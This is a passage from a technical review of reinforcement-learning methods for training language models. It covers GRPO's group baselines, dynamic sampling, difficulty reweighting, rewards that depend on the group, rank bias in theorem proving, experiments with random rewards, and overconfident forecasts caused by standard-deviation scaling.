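Suppose half the questions in a training set have a success rate of 0.5 and half have a success rate of 0.05. After filtering, the easier questions supply about three quarters of the groups, but a group from a harder question produces an update about three times as large in units of $\nabla p$. Filtering drops a third of all groups, so refilling the batch makes the total update 1.5 times as large. Refilling also reduces noise, since more groups contribute.

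*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of medium-difficulty questions. This is true of the groups that fill the batch, but not of the average update. Very hard questions do still rarely produce any signal, as the paper also argues. A question with a success rate of 0.01 produces one large update in about every 13 groups sampled, so its contribution is noisy. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses this by spending more samples on harder questions.

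Redrawing responses to the same question until they differ does change the weights. The average update becomes the one in the third column of the table, so a question with a success rate of 0.01 or 0.99 gets about 13 times the weight of one at 0.5. When the success rate $p$ is near 0, the weight is proportional to $1/p$, and when it is near 1, to $1/(1-p)$, much as it is when training divides by the variance.

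Other stopping rules lead to other objectives. Davis and Recht consider a program that samples until it has a fixed number of correct responses and then trains only on those. This method maximizes $\log p$, the objective that MaxRL approaches with large groups. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that stops sampling a question once it has a correct response or reaches a limit, and keeps the wrong responses too. With up to four rounds of eight responses, a question with a success rate of 0.05 would yield a correct response 81% of the time, compared with 34% for a single round. If every response is wrong, the method replaces one with a correct response saved from earlier in training, if there is one.

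Evidence on whether dynamic sampling helps is mixed. Yu and colleagues added it last in a series of changes to GRPO, and it raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the changes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it held back accuracy after about step 75 and made training use more compute. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can remove correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule cannot do this because it drops whole groups, so the cause of the lower accuracy remains unclear.

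### A correction for hard and easy questions

Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW) to correct the error they identify. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's accuracy across recent batches and compares each group's mean $\hat p$ with it. It then multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\,e^{|\hat p-C|}\quad\text{or}\quad\lambda\,e^{-|\hat p-C|}.$$

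If the group did worse than $C$, HA-DW gives correct responses the larger multiplier and wrong responses the smaller one. If the group did better, wrong responses get the larger multiplier. With $C=0.5$ and one correct response out of eight, HA-DW multiplies the correct response's advantage by $1.46\lambda$ and each wrong response's advantage by $0.69\lambda$.

The researchers added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and used each to train Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems with groups of eight responses. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and algorithm, and accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Five repeated runs with GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model gave consistent gains on every mathematics benchmark, so chance variation between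 runs does not explain those gains.

Whether HA-DW works by removing a bias is less clear. The table gives average mathematics accuracy for variants of GRPO training on Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 46.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 47.0 |
| HA-DW, λ = 1 | 47.4 |
| HA-DW, λ = 1.3 | 48.7 |
| HA-DW on hard questions only | 48.2 |
| HA-DW, same number of generated tokens as GRPO | 48.0 |

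More than half of the 2.2-point gain comes from raising λ from 1 to 1.3. λ multiplies every advantage by the same number, so it cannot correct an error that depends on difficulty. Raising it is more like raising the learning rate, and Yang and colleagues do not report tuning GRPO's learning rate for comparison. They also tried seven values of λ and reported the best one on the same five benchmarks, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new tests.

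At a success rate of 0.05, going from 8 to 16 responses per group cuts the error in the average mixed-group baseline by about 60%. If this error were limiting GRPO's performance, the larger groups should have produced much of HA-DW's gain, but they added only half a point.

The training runs did not match the theorem's setting either. According to the paper's list of settings, filtering was off in every run, even those with DAPO. Zero-variance groups therefore stayed in the batch, and when they do, the group mean without scaling already gives hard and easy questions the same factor.

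HA-DW also has to infer a question's difficulty from the group itself. The theorem starts from a known success rate, but training code has only the group's results, and an easier question can also produce a poor result by chance. Yang and colleagues took 50 MATH questions that the 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 responses to each. Their argument requires a success rate below one in eight, but only 24 of the questions met that condition. In a similar set from DAPO's training data, 15 of 50 did.

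A simpler explanation is that HA-DW changes the weight of each question, as the methods in the previous section do. For large groups with $C=0.5$ and λ = 1, the earlier formula for separate weights on correct and wrong responses multiplies a question's weight by 1.52 at success rates of 0.05 and 0.95, and by 1 at 0.5. If $C$ rises to 0.7, the factor is 1.85 for the hard question (0.05) and 1.26 for the easy one (0.95). The gains on MATH500 came from its hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4%, and reweighting hard questions alone gave most of the improvement. Extra weight on hard questions can help even when there is no bias to correct. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds such a weight directly to DAPO, amplifying correct responses to hard questions to make training more efficient.

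This extra weight makes accurate verification more important. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some hard questions, HA-DW's lead over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

### Rewards that depend on the other responses

The group mean causes a more serious problem when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. For example, developers may add a bonus for differing from the other responses, to keep a model's answers varied. Each response then affects the other rewards in its own baseline, which violates the independence condition in the baseline proof.

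Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what training then maximizes. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the others can expect when $y$ is in their group. Up to a constant factor, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

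The gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha=1$, because a response that raises the others' rewards should get credit for it. Without a baseline, $\alpha=0$. Subtracting the group mean or the leave-one-out mean gives $\alpha=-1/(G-1)$, so the update penalizes a response for raising the others' rewards. For ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is constant, so $\alpha$ doesn't matter.

Suppose a group has two responses, each with a quality of 0.8, and the reward is quality multiplied by 1 plus twice the distance between them. Each response earns 2.4 if the two are completely different and 0.8 if they are identical. Either way, both rewards equal the group mean, so both advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect. For a bonus that depends symmetrically on pairs of responses, the update keeps a fraction $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of its proper weight, where $G$ is the number of responses in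 the group. This fraction is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches 1/2.

Increasing the bonus can sometimes make up for this. With four responses, tripling a symmetric bonus restores its intended weight. This does not work with two responses. Gao and colleagues also show that no adjustment fully repairs a bonus that is multiplied by quality, like the one in the example.

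Their alternative, Team-GRPO, measures what each response adds to its group. Writing $R(\mathcal G)$ for the total reward of the group and $R(\mathcal G\setminus y_i)$ for the total computed as if response $i$ were absent, the advantage is

$$A_i=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus y_i).$$

The subtracted term does not depend on response $i$, so it is a valid baseline. With two responses, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Gao and colleagues use an estimated baseline instead. Rewards based on pairwise comparisons require no extra model calls, but a reward from a judge that reads the whole group requires one extra call per response.

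They tested the methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers from many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer like a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so the best policy reproduces the country's mix of opinions. The reward was twice the share of people who gave the chosen answer, minus the share of the other sampled responses that matched it. With two responses, the penalty for matching cancels because it is the same for both, which leaves a reward for the most popular answer. The table gives the squared error on new questions after 200 steps. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

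| Method | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no scaling | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Training without a group-dependent baseline gave an error of 0.131, lower than training with the group mean at any group size. With the group mean and two responses per group, at least 90% of the model's answers agreed with each other on 97% of the test items. Larger groups reduced the error, but it eventually stopped falling because, as the group grows, the method approaches the result of training without a baseline, which is also wrong.

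NoveltyBench counts the distinct answers among ten responses to an open-ended request. The untrained model averaged 4.33. Training in pairs with the group mean lowered this to 2.65 despite the diversity bonus, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. The group mean did produce better individual answers, with a quality score of 9.04 for the first response compared with 8.51, so a developer who looked only at single answers could miss the loss of variety.

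### One response per question

Methods that sample only one response per question, like those Schwab studied, can use the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline. This baseline ignores question difficulty, so with a batch mean of 0.5, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 whether the policy solves the question 5% or 95% of the time. By contrast, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO's baseline "prompt-local".

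The main drawback of a batch-wide baseline is noise. If the size of the score is unrelated to the reward, the noise grows with the average squared advantage. For either of these questions, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, with the question's own success rate as the baseline.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) instead keeps a running estimate of the success rate for each question and subtracts it from the reward. A correct answer to a question with an estimate of 0.95 then has an advantage of 0.05, and there are no zero-variance groups to discard. The estimate must be the one from before the current response. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026), which adopts this baseline, moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each new reward. Subtracting the updated estimate would multiply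 the advantage by $1-\eta$. Unlike the factor of 7/8 in groups of eight, this factor would vary between questions, because $\eta$ depends on how often the program has seen the question and how much the policy has changed since.

Single-stream Policy Optimization then subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that these two numbers are the same for every response in the batch, whereas GRPO's standard deviation differs between questions. Batch-wide scaling therefore does not change the relative weights of hard and easy questions.

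Subtracting the batch's mean advantage can still reverse the sign of an individual advantage. If the policy has improved since the program recorded its baseline estimates, the mean advantage in a batch might be 0.10. A correct response with an advantage of 0.05 then becomes −0.05, and the update lowers its probability. These shifts cancel over many batches, as they do for any valid baseline, but they add noise. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) warns that this problem can hamper exploration in PPO, where a critic supplies the estimates. Removing batch normalization left training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. This change removed both the subtraction and the division by the standard deviation, and the paper attributes the improvement mainly to removing the division. As the policy masters its training questions, the remaining advantages shrink, and dividing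 by their standard deviation enlarges them again.

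## Unlikely solutions, random rewards and habits the model already has

Two correct answers to the same question receive the same advantage, even if the policy writes one half the time and the other once in a hundred attempts. Training can still strengthen the common answer far more, because it appears in more groups. The policy may then succeed more often on the first attempt but lose solutions it used to find by trying many times. Experiments with random rewards suggest that training can also strengthen a model's habits even when the reward contains no information about them.

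### Why common answers gain most

Suppose a question has one common correct answer, one rare correct answer and 49 wrong answers, and the policy has a separate logit for each answer. The table gives the average policy-gradient update to first order, for a step of size 1.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.50 | 1 | +12.5% |
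| Rare and correct | 0.01 | 1 | −11.5% |
| Each of 49 wrong answers | 0.01 | 0 | −12.5% |

When one correct answer is 50 times as likely as another, the success rate rises, but all of the gain comes from the common answer. The average update to an answer's logit is $\pi(y)\,(R(y)-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so the common answer's logit rises 50 times as much as the rare one's. Because probabilities add up to 1, even a correct answer becomes less likely if its logit rises less than the probability-weighted average.

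GRPO's normalization does not cause this. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation only doubles every entry in the last column. Natural policy gradient would raise the probabilities of both correct answers by the same proportion.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* describes how a single group updates a policy with a separate logit for each response. Each sampled response's logit changes in proportion to its advantage, and the logits of unsampled responses don't change. The rare correct answer in the example appears in only 8% of groups of eight. In the other 92%, it gets no direct reinforcement, and its probability falls whenever the common answer's logit rises enough.

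### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for this effect in a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a perfect checker, a developer can sample hundreds of proofs and keep any that works, so pass@k at large k matters as much as the success rate.

One pass of GRPO over about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, substantially raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT's pass@1 through pass@16 on 200 other theorems. The gain shrank as the number of attempts allowed per test theorem grew, and at the largest numbers, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

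Improving pass@k at large k requires raising the probability of solutions whose probability is around $1/k$. Suppose training multiplies the success rate $p$ on a theorem by 1.2, roughly what the usual clipping limit allows. Pass@k then changes from $1-(1-p)^k$ to $1-(1-1.2p)^k$. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, pass@1 rises by ten percentage points and pass@512 stays at practically 100%. For one that it proves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 barely changes but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

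To see whether GRPO did this, the researchers ranked the 32 sampled proof attempts for each of the first 800 training theorems by their probability under the starting model. For each rank, they computed the share of correct proofs that had become more probable by the end of training. This share was high for the most likely proofs and close to zero for the least likely ones, a pattern they call "rank bias".

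The same bias appeared in a toy problem without language. A small network took ten numbers as input and chose among 128 actions, each with a hidden list of ten numbers. An action earned a reward of 1 if the dot product of the two lists was at least 1. After 200 steps of GRPO, pass@32 improved on this task but fell on harder versions that required a dot product of 4 or 5.

The earlier example with a common and a rare correct answer only partly explains these measurements. It shows why rare proofs become less likely relative to common ones on average, but the researchers measured proofs that training had sampled and rewarded. They point out that GRPO's objective does not favor likely proofs, and they suspect that the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, is responsible. Updates from training on other theorems could also contribute by reinforcing common ways of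 writing proofs.

### Rewarding less likely proofs

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward of correct proofs that the policy already finds likely:

$$r_i=R_i\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

The reward ranks the responses in each group by likelihood, with the likeliest ranked lowest. In a group of 32, a correct proof earns about 0.75 if it is the likeliest and about 1 if it is the least likely. Wrong proofs still earn 0, and training skips groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. Like the diversity bonuses described earlier, this reward depends on the rest of the group, so the group mean is not a strictly valid baseline.

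The adjustment can lower the probability of common correct proofs, not just slow its growth. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least likely, the mean reward is about 0.84. The twelve most likely correct proofs receive less than that, so the update makes them less likely.

He, Fried and Welleck also tried making two or three passes over each batch of proofs instead of one. Early passes push the likely proofs up to the clipping limit, so later passes mostly affect the less likely ones. The table shows how many training theorems each method solved within 32 attempts during the single pass through the data.

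| Method | Passes per batch | Penalty on drift | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward and the extra passes both improved pass@k at large k on the held-out theorems. The reward slightly lowered accuracy at one and two attempts, and the extra passes slowed training. Raising only the penalty on drift from the starting model stopped pass@k from falling but hardly lifted it above its starting level, so the stronger penalty does not explain the improvement.

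A larger run with the unlikeliness reward, trained on about 11,000 theorems, reached 88.8% at pass@128 on the held-out theorems. The starting model reached 83.1%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained from the same model with GRPO, reached 87.5%. On miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead, at 51.2% to 50.6%. GRPO can therefore improve pass@128 without any correction for rank bias, as it did in DeepSeek's training.

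Cursor similarly reports that the average performance and best-of-K performance (the best result among K attempts) of its coding model Composer 2 both rose during reinforcement learning. This is evidence against a general trade-off between the two, although it doesn't rule out a drop in best-of-K performance at larger K.

### Changing the balance between correct and wrong answers

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* also tests whether the equal total weight of correct and wrong responses in a GRPO group limits exploration. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with groups of eight responses, multiplying the advantages of correct responses by ten in some runs and dividing them by ten in others.

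Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on all three test sets, but its pass@256 fell below the starting model's on MATH and AMC23. Multiplying by ten gave lower pass@k than GRPO at large k on MATH and AIME 2025. It also produced the fastest drop in entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. Dividing by ten gave higher pass@k than GRPO on every test set and matched the starting model at pass@256, though training sometimes became unstable later.

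Apart from the step size, these changes have the same effect as moving the baseline. In the group with two correct responses out of eight, dividing the positive advantages by ten leaves +0.17 for correct responses and −0.58 for wrong ones, which is equivalent to raising the baseline from 0.25 to 0.77. Multiplying them by ten is equivalent to lowering the baseline to about 0.03. By the earlier formula for separate weights on correct and wrong responses, neither change alters the direction of the average update on a question when groups are large.

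Both changes alter individual updates. With a very low baseline, an update mainly raises the probability of the correct answers sampled, so the policy concentrates on them early. With a high baseline, an update mainly lowers the probability of the wrong answers sampled, and that probability spreads over all other answers, correct or not. The two multipliers also change the relative weight of hard and easy questions, so the experiment does not isolate exploration. In a separate test, raising entropy directly worsened performance and led to repetitive answers, so higher entropy alone does not explain the benefit.

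### Training on random rewards

Random rewards are a stricter test of what an algorithm does by itself. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, but gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the model was trained with correct rewards.

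A random reward should not teach a model anything. The advantage $A$ is independent of the response, so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Both factors on the right are zero, the first because advantages in a group sum to zero and the second by the earlier baseline proof. Because the second factor is zero, the average would be zero even without a baseline. With length normalization, however, the second factor becomes the $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/L]$ of Schwab's analysis, and random rewards would push the policy toward shorter answers if the group mean were not subtracted.

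Standard-deviation scaling also favors no direction here, because it depends only on the rewards, but it makes the random pushes larger, roughly doubling them with coin-toss rewards. The researchers also tried a reward probability of 0.001, which leaves about 98% of groups of 16 with no reward. In most of the rest, only one response is rewarded, and scaling raises its advantage from 0.94 to 3.87. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at every probability they tried except zero.

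The most visible change was in how often the model wrote Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so 65% of the time, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It answered correctly 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Other habits probably contributed: the model often repeated itself, and a reward for avoiding repetition also improved its scores. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

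### The clipping explanation

Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping. They sampled 1,024 responses at a time and used them for eight successive updates. After the first update, token probabilities no longer match those at sampling time, so clipping can take effect. Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, clipping removes further upward pushes but leaves downward ones. Below 0.8 times the old value, it does the reverse. The random pushes then no longer cancel out, and the average update moves token probabilities back toward the range between these limits.

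Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which it can't reach, so only the lower limit of 0.68 can affect it. Clipping at that limit pulls its probability upward. Rare tokens also have a lower limit, so the overall effect on them depends on how often they reach each limit.

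In support of this account, average token probability and the use of code both rose with clipping, while without it token probability stayed roughly constant and the use of code did not reliably increase. The researchers avoided clipping in three ways. Deleting it from the training code made results vary widely between random seeds, though some runs still reached high accuracy. The other two methods used each batch for only one update, which gave stable accuracy but reduced the number of updates to an eighth. That reduction alone could explain the smaller change.

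The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, left the exact mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 both present clipping as the explanation.

Strengthening a habit improves accuracy only if the habit leads to more correct answers. Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code, and random rewards left their accuracy flat or lowered it. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. One of the paper's authors warns in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that a faulty verifier could similarly push a policy toward its existing habits.

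### Memorized problems and a low starting score

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, it completed none of the problems.

They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Similarly, *Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but that most of the gains from uninformative rewards vanished on AIME 2025, which postdates the model.

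Contamination of the training data and clipping are compatible explanations, because training may have strengthened memorized solutions through clipping. The arithmetic test also differs from competition problems in more than familiarity, since a habit that helps on those problems may not help with long calculations.

Part of the gain was probably recovery from a poor prompt. *Spurious Rewards* reports that the starting model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 63.2% with another common prompt, and 68.8% when Latin placeholder text preceded the question. The 19.4-point gap between the default prompt and the placeholder text is almost as large as the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template lowered the starting score, and that much of the apparent improvement brought the model back to its accuracy without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious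 Rewards* among papers that reported lower starting scores than standardized evaluations did.

### Replications with and without clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method related to natural policy gradient. With GRPO, it rose under one random seed and fell under another. In a separate test with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. This supports the idea that GRPO favors existing habits, but GRPO differs from RLOO in both scaling and clipping, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference is responsible.

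In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the training settings of *Spurious Rewards* but used a different prompt, and they got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

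That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares average absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero and largely cancels over many updates, while a much smaller push that always points the same way could still accumulate. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, because clipping cannot have caused their improvement.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping lowered entropy in their runs, while entropy rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. They also show that a policy can change even when its average gradient is zero, because finite random steps change its entropy in proportion to the square of the step size. With two options and no clipping, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is higher. A fall in entropy does not determine which option becomes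 more likely, which may be why different seeds gave different results.

They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harmfully mislabel fewer of their answers. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct responses by $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ on average. Accurate rewards would give those responses the same amount in total, so their total advantage under random rewards is zero on average. The calculation can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

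Their experiments show gains outside the Qwen-Math models too. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. However, both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500, so this does not rule out memorization.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeats such runs from checkpoints saved during a model's pretraining. At each of nine checkpoints, both runs with correct rewards raised the score. Of 72 runs with random rewards from the same checkpoints, 26 raised the score and 45 lowered it. This looks more like a random walk with a slight downward drift than a general benefit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, treats the cause of the Qwen gains as an open question because the studies differ in their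 prompts, clipping and models.

The role of standard-deviation scaling is also unclear from these comparisons. RLOO, which has neither scaling nor clipping, stayed flat, while GRPO without clipping varied widely between runs. Scaling might explain the difference by enlarging the random steps, but the learning rate or the number of updates could also explain it. Training with Dr. GRPO on random rewards, with clipping and the number of updates held fixed, would help separate these effects.

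## Training a forecaster and the overconfidence that scaling causes

The effect of standard-deviation scaling is easier to isolate in forecasting than in the random-reward experiments. On a mathematics question, which has a right answer, scaling mainly changes how much weight the question gets. A forecaster states a probability for an uncertain event, so its reward depends partly on luck. Scaling can then change which answer training favors on a single question.

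In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (August 2025), Bereket and Leskovec used four methods to train models to predict yes/no outcomes. GRPO produced highly overconfident forecasts, while PPO, RLOO and GRPO without scaling did not.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right, but a suitable reward can still make 70% the best answer on average. Bereket and Leskovec used the log-likelihood reward. For a forecast $f$, it is $\log f$ if the event happens and $\log(1-f)$ if it does not. If the event's true rate is $q$, the expected reward is

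$$q\log f+(1-q)\log(1-f),$$

which is largest at $f=q$. For an event with a rate of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, a forecast of 0.5 earns −0.69, and a forecast of 0.99 earns −1.39. Statisticians call a reward a strictly proper scoring rule if only the true probability maximizes its average. Another example is the Brier reward, $-(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

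The main measure of calibration in these experiments is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts into ten bins and, for each bin, find the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an error near 0.

### Synthetic questions and gene experiments

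The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was only a table of adjustable numbers. For each category, it chose one of 99 tokens standing for the probabilities 0.01 to 0.99.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-targeting tool, to reduce the activity of single genes in cells. Each question named a gene and described a pattern of gene activity by listing 15 marker genes. The model gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that reducing the named gene's activity would strongly affect the pattern. The data covered about 2,000 genes and 50 patterns, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Test questions asked about genes that the model had not seen in training. Every method sampled four responses per question,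 and none used length normalization.

The table gives the calibration error, the accuracy when any forecast above 0.5 counts as a yes, and the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen yes case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting half.

| Task and method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
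| Synthetic, GRPO without scaling | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR, GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CRISPR, GRPO without scaling | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CRISPR, RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CRISPR, PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic questions, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for categories with a rate above one half and 0.01 for those below. This explains the size of its error, because rates between 0.5 and 1 average about 0.75, which makes a forecast of 0.99 too high by about 0.24 on average. Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because 0.6 and 0.99 both count as a yes. The AUROC falls because the model no longer distinguishes a 60% event from a 95% one.

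Clipping, one possible cause of the results in the random-reward experiments, does not cause the overconfidence here. Bereket and Leskovec trained on the synthetic questions with one update per batch, which makes clipping irrelevant, and with ten updates per batch under clipping limits of 0.2, the usual value, and 0.001, which clips far more often. GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 in all three cases, while the other methods' errors never exceeded 0.008. All four CRISPR runs used clipping, and three of them were well calibrated.

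The CRISPR figure for GRPO comes from step 180, long after the model's reward on validation questions had started falling. The researchers used that step to see where GRPO's forecasts were heading. For each of the other three methods, they chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which was also step 180. A developer who stopped GRPO training at its peak validation reward would probably have got a less overconfident model.

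### Why scaling upsets the balance

Suppose the forecasts in a group cluster near $f$, and one of them is a small amount $d$ above the group's average. The program scores every response on the same outcome. If the event happens, this response's reward is about $d/f$ above the group mean. If it does not happen, the reward is about $d/(1-f)$ below the mean. Averaged over outcomes, the unscaled advantage is

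$$d\left(\frac{q}{f}-\frac{1-q}{1-f}\right)=\frac{d\,(q-f)}{f(1-f)}.$$

This is positive if the group's forecasts are below $q$, negative if they are above it, and zero at $f=q$. Training therefore moves the forecasts toward the true rate. An overconfident forecaster often gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and the sizes of those gains and losses correct its overconfidence.

Standard-deviation scaling removes this difference in size. If the forecasts in the group have standard deviation $s$, their rewards have a standard deviation of about $s/f$ when the event happens and $s/(1-f)$ when it does not. Dividing by these gives an advantage of $+d/s$ in the first case and $-d/s$ in the second, for an average of

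$$\frac{d}{s}\,\big(q-(1-q)\big)=\frac{d}{s}\,(2q-1).$$

The current forecast $f$ no longer appears, so whatever its value, the update favors higher forecasts if the event happens more than half the time and lower ones if it happens less than half the time.

The table shows this for an event with a rate of 0.7. The response's forecast is 0.01 above the group's average, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.01.

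| Group's forecasts near | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average without scaling | Average with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.020 | −0.020 | +0.008 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | +0.014 | −0.033 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.011 | −0.100 | −0.022 | +0.4 |

A different proper scoring rule would not help. The Brier reward changes with the forecast at a rate of $2(1-f)$ when the event happens and $-2f$ when it does not, and scaling cancels these factors in the same way. When the forecasts in a group are close together, every proper scoring rule behaves like a linear reward that equals $f$ if the event happens and $1-f$ if it does not. The linear reward is not proper, because its average is highest at a forecast of 0 or 1.

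*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a related property that holds even when the forecasts do not cluster. Multiplying all the rewards for one outcome by a constant leaves the scaled advantages unchanged. For example, if a developer made every reward for a no ten times as large, the best forecast for the event in the table would fall from 0.7 to 0.19, but GRPO would compute the same advantages.

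### Comparison with the original explanation

Bereket and Leskovec explain the overconfidence without assuming that forecasts cluster. In their approximation, scaling divides the yes part of the expected advantage by $\sigma_1$ and the no part by $\sigma_0$, the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards after each outcome. Ye and colleagues prove a large-group version for any number of outcomes. For a yes/no event, and without the small constant that code adds to the divisor, the update points toward honest forecasting of a different probability:

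$$\tilde q=\frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1+(1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

In a tight group, $\sigma_1$ is proportional to $1/f$ and $\sigma_0$ to $1/(1-f)$, so

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

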